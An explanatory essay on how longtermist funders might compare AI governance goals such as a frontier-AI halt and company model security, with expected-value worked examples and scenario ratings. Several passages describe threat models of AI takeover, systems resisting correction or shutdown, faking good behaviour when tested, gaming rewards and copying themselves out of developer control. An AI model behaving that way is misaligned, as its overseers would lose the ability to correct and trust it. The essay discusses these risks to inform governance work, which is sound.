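# How to prioritise among goals in long-termist AI governance

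## What the choice among goals is

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how the development and use of AI affect society. Some people work on it out of concern for the very long-term future. They think decisions about AI, perhaps in the next few years, could settle how humanity fares for thousands of years or longer. Many goals look worth pursuing to them, but nobody can pursue all of them equally. These goals include halting work on the most capable systems, keeping a careful developer ahead, preventing seizures of power, and giving governments the staff and knowledge to respond.

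Suppose a funder can support one more project. One applicant wants to work out how the United States and China could agree to stop building the most powerful AI systems, and how each could check that the other had stopped. Another wants to help AI companies protect their models from theft. Both projects might make a catastrophe less likely. The funder could compare their budgets and track records and still not know which to prefer, because that depends on what has to happen for the arrival of very powerful AI to go well.

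Funders face this choice. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invited work of both kinds in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. The request covered cybersecurity for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and paths to multilateral agreements. A typical first grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future matter greatly, or most, when we choose what to do. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give a calculation that shows why longtermists care about AI. They suppose that an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction has at least a 0.1% chance of happening over the coming century, and that spending $1 billion would avert it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The spending would then cut the risk by one in 100,000, which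 is one in a trillion for each $100. Their main estimate is that the future holds 10²⁴ lives, so each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, it does as much good as saving 100. The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures. The calculation also assumes that someone has already chosen good uses for the billion dollars, which the funder doesn't know how to do.

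Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human experts in nearly all cognitive work. It might follow soon after transformative AI, since capable AI systems can help build their successors. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is difficult partly because developers train systems with rewards that are only a proxy for what the developers want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different aims can produce the same behaviour in training, so good behaviour in training doesn't show which aim a system has. The most advanced systems can also often detect when someone is testing them.

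An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A populous world under a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would also count.

### From end goal to intervention

The goals in dispute are more specific than "prevent existential catastrophe", which is too vague to act on, but broader than "fund this workshop", whose value depends on the broader goals it serves. In late 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which defined an intermediate goal as one more specific and directly actionable than reducing existential risk from AI, but less so than a particular intervention. The survey gave "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" as an example from global health, and asked about 53 candidate goals for AI.

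*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers most of the steps from an end goal to an intervention. Its end goal is that humanity avoids extinction. To achieve this, it proposes a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe. A Halt needs an "Off Switch", the paper's name for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand. An Off Switch in turn needs governments to control the specialised chips that train advanced models and to monitor how developers use them. The intervention could be, for example, a law requiring chip sellers to report every large buyer to a national register. Each step is a means to the one before it and a reason for the one after it.

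But one intervention can serve several goals. Barnett and Scher argue that an Off Switch would be worth having even for people who doubt that AI will escape control, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. A government determined to outpace its rivals might want the chip register too. Two people can therefore support the same law while wanting opposite things from it, so we can't tell from an intervention alone which goal it serves.

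The work itself falls along a spectrum from foundational to applied:

- Strategy research tries to find out which high-level goals are worth pursuing. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive belong here, since slowly growing a large field of experts makes less sense if it arrives soon.
- Tactics research looks for plans to reach a goal already chosen, such as a design for the chip register.
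- Policy development turns a plan into a precise request that an official or a company could act on.
- Advocacy is the work of getting the request adopted, including the choice of who should make it, to whom and when.
- Implementation is what civil servants or company staff then do. A small loophole at this stage can make a good law useless.

The order is not strict. An advocate may learn that no government will accept a register, and the tactics researchers must then think again. Foundational research can also be narrow. How much a language model improves as it gets bigger is a narrow question, but it is still strategy research if the answer changes the forecast. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, divides the field differently, into work that clarifies the problem, identifies options or prescribes policy. According to the review, most work so far has tried to reduce uncertainty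 about "strategic parameters", features of the world such as the speed of AI progress or the identity of the leading developers. Different beliefs about these parameters lead people to different goals.

The direct impact of AI governance work is the good that comes from choosing the right goals and achieving them. Its indirect impact includes other benefits, such as a researcher learning the subject, earning credibility with officials, or drawing new people into the field. These benefits can justify research on tactics for a goal that may turn out to be wrong. They are much less useful to a funder choosing between two applications, because almost any competent project trains somebody. They also do less to justify passing a law than writing a paper, because a paper on a mistaken plan does little damage, while a mistaken law can make it harder for the next government to write a better one.

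### Why the goals compete

Part of the problem is scarcity, often less of money than of staff time and political attention. Coefficient Giving expected its AI governance giving to grow in 2026, but still decided to move staff time away from its open call and towards gaps it would identify itself. Political attention is scarcer still, because a minister or senator who takes up one AI proposal has less time and goodwill left for the next.

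The harder problem is that some goals work against each other. One popular goal is a large American lead over China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for it in a 2024 essay series. He said that a country well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down to get safety right, and can then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Another popular goal is enough trust between the two countries to agree on limits. Rendall and colleagues argue that pursuing the lead damages this trust. Racing makes joint safety research harder, encourages secrecy, and may push China into a race that, in their reading, it has not clearly joined. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue that the usual reasons for racing, above all that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, are also reasons to expect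 the race to end in disaster.

Aschenbrenner's plan includes cooperation, but it comes after one side has gained a lead. The plan therefore works only if the leader can gain that lead without provoking a war and then wants the safety regime, and Rendall and colleagues doubt both. Whoever is right, a funder who splits the budget evenly between gaining a lead and building trust has not simply hedged, because each grant may partly undo the other's work.

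Not every pair of goals conflicts like this. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine broad views of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI companies looks desirable on almost all of them, while a longer American lead looks less valuable on those that try to preserve a balance of power. This probably favours the funder's second applicant, but better security may not be desirable in every scenario. In one scenario in Barnett and Scher, countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This requires security good enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor and interfere with the projects. Someone who hoped for that outcome would want company security to improve only up to a point.

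### The harms at stake

Barnett and Scher name four dangers that goals in this field are meant to prevent. The one they fear most is AI takeover, in which systems pursuing unintended aims take control from humans. Even without malice, a sufficiently capable system would have reason to gather power and resist correction, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown.

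Misuse means that people use AI to cause a catastrophe. The standard example is a small group using AI to make a biological weapon it could not have made otherwise.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could lead to great-power war. States might feel pressure to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Two rivals might each wrongly believe they would win, because AI capability is harder to count than missiles. And a state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, though Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what still looks like harmless research.

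The last danger is that a person or small group uses AI to seize and keep power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police, who might refuse orders and who grow old. Greaves and MacAskill describe a leader who replaces them with AI, crushes all opposition and finally passes control to an AI successor built to share the leader's aims. Lock-in is the general term for values or power arrangements becoming fixed for a very long time. It can happen without a tyrant, since a well-meaning world authority could entrench a mistake just as firmly.

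Few plans reduce all of these dangers at once. Barnett and Scher favour a Halt, which they rate as low-risk for takeover, misuse and war, but even they give it only a middling rating for lock-in. They rate an American national project to build advanced AI first as low-risk for misuse and high-risk for the other three. These ratings are their own judgements, and an advocate of the national project would score it differently.

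### Theories of victory

A list of dangers to avoid does not specify a goal to pursue. Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, then writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024) that the field should borrow the idea of a theory of victory from military strategy. In AI governance, this is a complete account of how humanity gets through the arrival of transformative AI to a lasting good state. It consists of an endgame and a strategy for reaching it.

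Katzke and Bullock require the endgame to provide existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future. A low risk isn't enough, because small risks add up. If the risk is one in a thousand each year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37%. The endgame must also leave later generations free to change course. The strategy must be plausible and include actions that somebody can take, which rules out hoping for luck. The whole theory should hold up whether AI arrives soon or late and whether alignment proves easy or hard, which probably means it has to be a set of conditional plans.

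They offer three candidates. One is a moratorium, in which countries agree to ban AI development beyond some threshold and enforce the ban by controlling computing power. This removes the danger for as long as the ban holds, and humanity can lift it later. The ban would be hard to maintain because every state would have reason to fear that a rival was cheating, and because it would postpone the large benefits expected from advanced AI. The record on nuclear weapons is mixed, since efforts to stop their spread have gone better than efforts to abolish them.

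An "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to enforce existential security on everyone else. The first country or company to build transformative AI might create it alone, or several might create it by agreement. Katzke and Bullock compare the first route to Bertrand Russell's 1945 suggestion that the United States use its brief monopoly on the atomic bomb to impose disarmament on others. A Leviathan would solve the enforcement problem, but any mistake in its design would be very hard to reverse, and the plan works only if its builders can align it.

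Katzke and Bullock propose rejecting the Leviathan if the first transformative system is more likely to have harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed. This test doesn't quite work. If the chance of harmful goals is 30% and the chance of a successful moratorium is 20%, the test favours a moratorium with an 80% chance of failure over a Leviathan with a 30% chance of failure. It would be better to compare the two chances of failure, though even that assumes both failures would be equally bad.

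Defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, means speeding up protective technologies so that they stay ahead of harmful ones. Governments might fund work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI safety, and ban some offensive technologies. But companies mostly pursue profit, and it is often unclear beforehand whether a technology will favour attack or defence. Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic about this approach because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

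Katzke and Bullock don't choose among the theories, but they ask people in the field to state which one they hold, because an intervention that helps one can set back another. They suggest that anyone who can't decide should prefer work that supports several theories, such as raising public awareness of the risks. If little such work exists, they suggest it may be better to commit fully to one theory or a few compatible ones.

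People hold roughly four views on what should come first. Barnett and Scher would prioritise halting frontier development above all else, starting with the means to enforce a halt. Others expect or want development to continue and would try to steer it, for instance by keeping a careful developer in the lead. Some would look beyond survival to who holds power and whose values prevail afterwards. People who doubt that anyone can yet predict which future is coming favour goals that help in many of them, such as the government capacity that Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want to build now while avoiding overregulation.

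## How to compare two goals

A funder weighing a project on halting AI development against one on company security needs a common measure for both. The usual one multiplies three quantities:

Value of extra work = (rise in the chance of achieving the goal) × (change in the chance of a good long-term outcome if someone achieves it) × (value at stake)

The rise in the chance of success includes only what the extra work adds. If governments were going to halt AI development anyway, more work on halting would add nothing, even if the halt did a lot of good. The middle quantity compares a future in which the goal succeeds with the same future in which it fails, and it can be negative. The value at stake is how much better a good long-term outcome is than a bad one.

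When two goals both work by making the same good outcome more likely, they can be compared without estimating how valuable that outcome is. A funder might need to choose one of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the number of future lives to compare AI work with malaria nets, but not to compare halting with security. This shortcut fails if one goal would also make the good outcome better, as people who look beyond survival hope to do.

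### A worked example

Suppose the funder has $1 million to give. The table gives invented figures for the money's effect on each goal, in percentage points.

| | Halting | Company security |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of achieving the goal | 0.1 | 1 |
| Change in the chance of a good outcome, if alignment is hard | +20 | +1 |
| Change in the chance of a good outcome, if alignment is not hard | −3 | +1 |

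A halt helps a lot if alignment is hard, because researchers need the time. If alignment is not hard, a halt is slightly harmful, because it mostly gives less careful developers a chance to catch up. Better security protects models from theft in either case.

If the funder thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard, a halt raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 3 = 3.9 percentage points on average. The halt grant adds only 0.1 points to the chance of a halt, so it is worth 0.001 × 0.039 = 0.000039 of the value at stake. The security grant is worth 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, about two and a half times as much.

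The ranking depends on the 30% chance that alignment is hard. Halting ranks higher if that chance is above about 57%, because a halt's average effect is then more than ten times that of better security. Below about 13%, a grant for a halt does harm on average. So two funders could accept every number in the table and still fund different goals because they disagree about how likely alignment is to be hard. The difficulty of alignment is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change which goal someone puts first.

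MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) warn in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* that the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations. For example, warning signs might make a halt easier to win if alignment is hard. Suppose the grant adds 0.2 points to the chance of a halt if alignment is hard and 0.057 points if it isn't. The average is still 0.1 points, but the grant is now worth about 0.000108, which narrowly beats security. The correction could also lower the grant's value. If the systems that are hardest to align also behave well whenever someone tests them, governments may see no reason to halt when a halt matters most.

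### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The formula is a version of a framework that grantmakers use to choose among causes as different as global health and criminal justice. The framework goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012), he wanted to pick causes by their potential impact and by how little other philanthropists were investing in them. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), he set out three factors. Importance is how much good a small, medium or large policy victory would do, tractability is the prospect of winning one, and crowdedness is how much of the existing advocacy pushes for similar goals.

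Most people now call these scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a group that gives careers advice, defines them so that they multiply together:

- Scale is the good done for each percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources.
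- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar or person represents.

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. For an AI governance goal, we can replace "percentage of the problem solved" with the chance of achieving the goal. Scale then covers the last two quantities in the formula, and tractability times neglectedness gives the rise in the chance per extra dollar. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that funders spend $50 million a year on halting and that each doubling of spending would add 3.5 percentage points to the chance of a halt. An extra $1 million is a 2% increase and adds about 0.1 points. If funders were already spending $500 million, the same grant would add about 0.01 points.

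Neglectedness matters here because each doubling of spending adds the same amount, so each dollar adds less than the one before. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish like this, because people take the best opportunities first. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if returns are constant instead, the newest worker achieves as much as the average one, and the amount already spent is no reason to avoid the goal. Some political goals may have increasing returns. A treaty campaign that is too small to be noticed might achieve nothing until it grows, so its tenth million dollars would do more than its first. Neglected goals are therefore more promising for research than for campaigns of this kind.

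Other people's spending can also be hard to count. AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their models, so a funder who adds up only charitable grants will think company security is more neglected than it is. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort on a problem, then lowers its tractability score to allow for everything else, since doubling the deliberate effort will solve less if companies have already done much of the work. This adjustment is legitimate, but a funder who forgets it will set the scores in the second column of the table too high.

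People usually find tractability the hardest factor to estimate, and it may also matter least. In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considered problems that are either solved or not, at a cost nobody knows beforehand. Suppose spending so far is *z*, each further doubling has the same chance of bringing the solution, and *p* is the chance of success by the time spending reaches a higher figure *y*. An extra dollar then adds *p* / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)) to the chance of success. Multiplying this by the benefit gives the three factors, with 1/*z* as neglectedness and *p* / ln(*y*/*z*) as tractability.

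A bad guess about how much spending a problem needs has a limited effect on estimated tractability, because tractability depends on the logarithm of that spending. If the problem takes 1,000 times the spending so far instead of 10 times, tractability falls by a factor of only three. Cotton-Barratt used a variant with annual spending to make a quick estimate for nuclear fusion. Assuming $5 billion in spending a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, each extra dollar would yield about $22 in benefits.

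The two exceptions are that the problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or far out of reach for now, like sending people to other stars. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a similar argument. Someone who thinks one cause is 100 times less tractable than a second must believe that the second is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the first. People who dismiss a worldwide halt usually mean that nobody has a feasible plan for one, which is a much stronger claim than that a halt would be difficult.

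Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that the funder now gives more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability, because causes that look hopeless in their second year can become tractable by their fifth. Its example is the funder's early support for the campaign to build more housing in American cities, which has since won major reforms in New York and California. The same change in weights would help the case for halting in the worked example. At a 30% chance that alignment is hard, a halt has nearly four times the effect of better security, and security ranks higher only because the grant is ten times as likely to bring it about. If the grant were in fact less than about four times as likely to do so, halting would rank higher.

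These comparisons are about where the next dollar does the most good. In a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt separated that question from how much the world should spend on something in total. Climate change may deserve far more money overall than a small neglected field, and the next dollar may still do more in the small field. Similarly, if the next dollar does more good in security than in halting, that doesn't mean security should get the whole budget, because its returns fall as money moves into it. Coefficient Giving uses the principle of equalising marginal returns in its global health giving, which means shifting money until the last dollar does as much good in one place as in another.

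### What the bare formula leaves out

Careful estimates of the three quantities would in principle cover everything that matters, but people tend to estimate only the obvious effects, so it helps to check a goal for several things separately.

The most important thing to compare is each goal's sign, meaning whether achieving it would do good or harm on balance. *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a case for a long pause, assumes that superintelligence arriving in the 2030s has a 50% chance of going well, which its author considers generous. It puts the chance at 70% if superintelligence is delayed until 2100, because researchers would have had decades to work out how to align it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* considers a pause that only some developers obey. If America pauses and China doesn't, China catches up. The companies that care most about safety are also the most likely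 to comply, so they fall behind those that care least. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different pauses. But a funder who backs the wrong kind does harm, and does more harm with a larger grant, while a mistake about the size of an effect usually does less damage.

Robustness is how well a goal holds up across the futures that someone thinks plausible. Suppose the funder can't settle on a 30% chance of hard alignment and will say only that the chance is between 10% and 60%. The security grant is worth 0.0001 across that range, while the halting grant's value runs from slightly harmful, at −0.000007, to slightly better than security, at 0.000108. A funder who trusts an exact figure should ignore the range and go by the average, so robustness matters most to people who doubt that anyone can supply such a figure.

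A goal that is easy to reverse is worth more than its average suggests, because people can change course as they learn more. If the funder could find out whether alignment is hard before choosing, it would back halting when it was hard and security when it wasn't, which would be worth 0.00013 on average instead of 0.0001. A commitment that nobody can undo gives up this gain. Katzke and Bullock see one advantage of a moratorium in the fact that humanity can lift it later. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* casts doubt on this. Some moratoriums ended quickly, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, but others became indefinite legal bans. The paper argues that pushing for a general pause without terms for ending it makes a permanent one more likely and would probably do net harm. In a strategy comparison from late 2024, Convergence Analysis sees a similar problem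 with an American race for the lead, which would damage the international trust needed to change course later.

Timing matters because most goals are useless if they are achieved after the event they were meant to prepare for. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) reports a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term and a further 35% chance during the next. On these figures, a goal achieved by January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time, and one that takes until January 2033 has a 37% chance. The slower goal would have to do about twice as much good to be worth the same. It sometimes does, because fields and organisations can grow for years. For example, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, has grown to more than 10,000 members since Ord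 co-founded it in 2009.

The order of developments also matters. In Cotton-Barratt's gold-mining example, dynamite gets gold out fast but destroys some of it for good, and miners who already have a good drill when dynamite becomes available have no reason to switch to it. Similarly, strong security does much more good if companies have it before they train a dangerous model, because later improvements can't recover a stolen copy.

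Goals also affect one another. Security makes a halt more valuable, because a halt among the known developers achieves less if someone else can carry on from a stolen copy. Security's score of +1 leaves this out. The score for a halt also leaves out the harm that a campaign for one can do, because the formula gives no weight to attempts that half succeed. Suppose the halting grant also adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a botched halt that only the careful companies obey, and that a botched halt would cut the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. The expected loss is 0.00005, which is more than the grant's benefit of 0.000039, so the grant now does harm overall.

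### Whether the safety lasts

A goal can make the next decade much safer and still add little to the long-term future. Suppose the yearly risk of existential catastrophe stays at 1% after transformative AI arrives. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is then about 63%. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is about 18%. A goal is sustainable if, once it is achieved, the yearly risk either keeps falling like this or starts so low that it hardly adds up over millions of years.

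*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, starts from a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, halving it for this century alone is worth only half a century of human life, because the risk returns to 20% in the next century. In this model, no cut in this century's risk can be worth more than one century of human life, which is far less than a trillion lives for $100.

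The result changes if humanity is passing through what Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a short dangerous stretch before a long safe one. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards, then halving it this century is worth about 100 centuries, which is 200 times as much. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a drop is weak. Longtermists who work on AI can answer that a well-aligned superintelligence, or institutions built to manage one, might bring the risk down, an argument that doesn't apply to most other risks. That is plausible, but it supports goals that lead to lasting security much more than goals that only get humanity through the next few years.

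The value at stake can be ignored when comparing two goals only if both bring equally lasting safety. A ten-year halt that ends with nothing solved only postpones the danger. The same halt is worth a great deal if researchers use it to make alignment work, or if governments use it to build institutions that outlast it. Company security has the same problem on a smaller scale, since protection has to improve as attackers do. It may still make sense to pursue an achievable short-term goal first and use the extra time to work on something permanent, but the value of a grant for the short-term goal then depends on whether anyone does that later work.

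### Ranking outcomes or adding them up

"A good long-term outcome" lumps together futures that many people would want to tell apart. In its strategy comparison, Convergence Analysis ranks them, with the most urgent aim at the top:

1. Prevent extinction, and prevent the lock-in of futures with more suffering than flourishing.
2. Prevent the lock-in of futures that fall far short of what is possible, and keep the world no worse than today's Western liberal democracies. An example of what to avoid is a surveillance state that is secure against existential risk, with an unaccountable elite but with lives worth living for most people.
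3. Prevent any unnecessary lock-in, even of good values.
4. Secure a future that is safe, holds many different values and can go on making moral and political progress.

Convergence Analysis presents the list as a set of heuristics that people with different moral views could share, and uses it to show how the best strategy depends on how hard alignment is and how much time is available. It describes the lower aims as next steps once the higher ones are met.

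Ranking outcomes in strict order, so that any gain on the top one outweighs any loss further down, leads to bad decisions. For example, a goal might cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but raise the chance of a permanent surveillance state by 10 points, at the expense of free and open futures. If preventing extinction ranks first, a strict ordering favours pursuing the goal. A weighted sum instead multiplies the value of each outcome by the change in its probability and adds the results. If extinction loses all the value of an open future and a surveillance state loses 30% of it, the goal gains 0.1 points and loses the equivalent of 3. It would be worth pursuing only if a surveillance state lost less than 1% of that value.

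A strict ordering also makes the lower lines almost irrelevant. Nearly every goal in AI governance changes the chance of extinction at least slightly, so the other three lines would only break ties. And because the risk never falls to zero, nobody could say when to move on to the next aim. The top line treats extinction and a future of lasting misery as equally bad, though many people think the misery is worse. A weighted sum can score extinction at zero and lasting misery below zero, so a goal that replaced extinction with lasting misery would count as harmful, as it probably should.

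The drawback of a weighted sum is that someone has to choose the weights. 80,000 Hours publishes a scoring table in which cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% scores the same as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year. It calls trade-offs between such different benefits extremely uncertain and sensitive to value judgements. A ranking avoids arguments about weights, which is useful when people who disagree about ethics have to work together. A funder could reasonably use the ranking to rule out any goal that clearly makes extinction or lasting misery more likely, and then compare the rest with rough weights.

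### Where the estimates break down

Nobody has measured the numbers in these calculations. The 50% and 70% in the case for a long pause are its author's guesses. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of AI takeover anywhere from 7% to 75%, depending on how much effort and political will go into preventing it, and these are also guesses. Multiplying guesses can compound their errors. If each of two numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of nine.

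80,000 Hours allows for this by trusting only large differences. It is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their scores differ by a factor of about 100, and treats differences of less than a factor of about 30 as close calls. By that standard, the worked example, where security wins by a factor of two and a half, is a close call. Some of its scores make one problem 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it thinks the real difference is smaller, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

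Karnofsky had similarly poor information in 2014. He thought he could sort policy areas into enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant, but had limited confidence even in that. He therefore looked for causes that clearly stood out on one factor and held up well on the others when compared with other standouts. This method discards information, but it stops a wild guess about one factor from deciding the whole comparison. It would not have settled the funder's choice, because halting stands out on scale and security stands out on tractability.

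Goals that are too broad are hard to compare because they can cover policies with different effects on the long-term future. "Halting AI" might mean a six-month pause by three American companies, a treaty with inspections that lasts for decades, or a permanent ban. 80,000 Hours notes that well-chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, as malaria does next to global health, and that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redrawing its boundaries. For example, an advocate of company security could make it look more pressing by counting only the protection of the most dangerous models against the most capable thieves.

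The most common mistake is probably to define a goal one way when estimating the chance of achieving it and another way when estimating its effect. A grant might well add 0.1 percentage points to the chance that some government adopts something called a pause, and a verified worldwide halt might well add 20 points to the chance of a good outcome. But multiplying these numbers doesn't give the value of the grant, because both must refer to the same halt, with the same participants, start date and conditions for ending it. A narrower goal usually has a larger effect if achieved but is less likely to be achieved. Company security also needs a consistent definition, because keeping out criminal gangs and keeping out rival states are different goals with different effects.

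## The case for halting frontier AI development first

In the worked example, a grant for halting lost to a grant for company security partly because the funder saw only a 30% chance that alignment is hard. People who would prioritise halting the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, think the danger is much greater. Barnett and Scher set out this view in the most detail. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began with technical alignment research and has worked mainly on policy and public communication since 2023. They think that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, humanity will by default lose control of it and probably die out.

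Barnett and Scher argue from the fact that developers don't program a modern AI system's aims into it. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its aims off those numbers afterwards. Barnett and Scher expect dangerous systems within years or decades, and they expect AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than ten years, perhaps much less. They admit that nobody knows exactly how hard alignment is, but think it could take decades of research. If they are right, superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone can control it.

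### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might respond, and rate each for the dangers they most want to avoid.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence to gain control over everyone else's AI | High | Low | High | High |
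| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government involvement | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold back each other's AI by threatening to attack it | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The National Project has precedents in the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about half a percent of American GDP in its peak years. Barnett and Scher list seven ways it could fail. China could overtake it, terrorists could get hold of its models, rivals could start a war, the technology could hit a limit, the AI could be misaligned, the AI might not deliver a decisive military advantage, or leaders could use it to seize power. If each failure had a 20% chance, independently of the others, the project would have only a 21% chance of avoiding all seven.

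This arithmetic exaggerates the danger because some of the failures are not disasters. If the technology hits a limit, for example, superintelligence doesn't arrive. Speed is the more serious problem. The project would probably use AI systems to do AI research, and might then reach superintelligence within months or a few years. The staff would have little time to notice that a system was faking good behaviour. Barnett and Scher point out that the staff could lose control just because they rushed, even if alignment were easy.

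Light-Touch resembles the current arrangement. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last, since governments are unlikely to leave companies alone once their systems can help design new weapons. They see three ways it could end well. The United States could use its lead to impose control on others, which carries the same dangers as the National Project. Defensive technology could keep up with offensive technology, but they doubt it will in every field, and threats of retaliation won't deter a suicidal terrorist. The United States and China could also agree to monitor each other while both slowly improve their systems.

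All three endings require alignment to be fairly easy. An agreement that banned only misaligned systems would avoid this problem, but no current method can reliably distinguish misaligned systems from aligned ones, so Barnett and Scher want to stop frontier development in general and not just the dangerous part.

The Threat of Sabotage doesn't rely on trust, and it has precedents, such as the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. But each side must be able to spot a dangerous project and disable it before it succeeds. Each side will also learn to block the attacks it has suffered, so the threats may weaken over time. Countries that had stopped racing for military advantage could still build a misaligned superintelligence for profit. Letting rivals inspect data centres and dismantling some data centres would make the arrangement more stable, but together these measures would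 already provide much of an Off Switch.

A Halt would have up to three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. They would then pause frontier development for months or years while they built the means to sustain a ban. Finally, they would maintain a global moratorium for as long as necessary, perhaps decades. Work on narrow systems, for example in medicine, could continue.

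The table probably understates the risks of the Halt. Barnett and Scher account for all the ways the National Project could go wrong when they rate it, but they list the difficulty of getting a Halt as a separate drawback and don't seem to count it in the risk ratings. The three "low" ratings describe a halt that countries have agreed on and can enforce, and a halt that collapsed after three years would deserve higher ones.

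### Why halting would outrank other goals

Keeping a careful or democratic developer ahead loses most of its value if nobody can control superintelligence. Barnett and Scher argue that China reaching it first would be about as bad as the United States doing so, because a misaligned system would cause extinction either way.

People who mainly want to prevent tyranny, share wealth fairly or improve the values that shape the future also need humanity to survive, since extinction would defeat every other goal. A halt would give them more time too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect world leaders to need years to deal with concentration of power, misuse and mass unemployment, even if alignment is solved quickly (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

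That gives almost everyone a reason to care about extinction, but it doesn't show that halting is the best way to prevent it. Extinction also isn't the only permanent catastrophe, and the Halt gets its worst rating on lock-in.

The case for putting halting first therefore depends on how much a halt would improve the outcome. If the chance that alignment is hard in the worked example rises from 30% to 90%, a halt raises the chance of a good outcome by an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 3 = 17.7 percentage points. The halting grant is then worth about 0.000177 of the value at stake, compared with 0.0001 for the security grant. The difference is less than a factor of two because the security grant is ten times as likely to achieve its goal. To put halting first, someone who accepts everything MIRI believes about the danger must also believe that extra work can noticeably raise the chance of a halt.

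Scher and colleagues argue that the case for a halt doesn't require extinction to be nearly certain, since even a 10% chance is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power. They are right that 10% is intolerable if there is a safer alternative. But at 10%, it also matters a great deal who builds superintelligence, because there is a 90% chance that the winner would survive to use it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can still favour a worldwide halt, but can't argue that nobody would win the race.

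### The ability to halt

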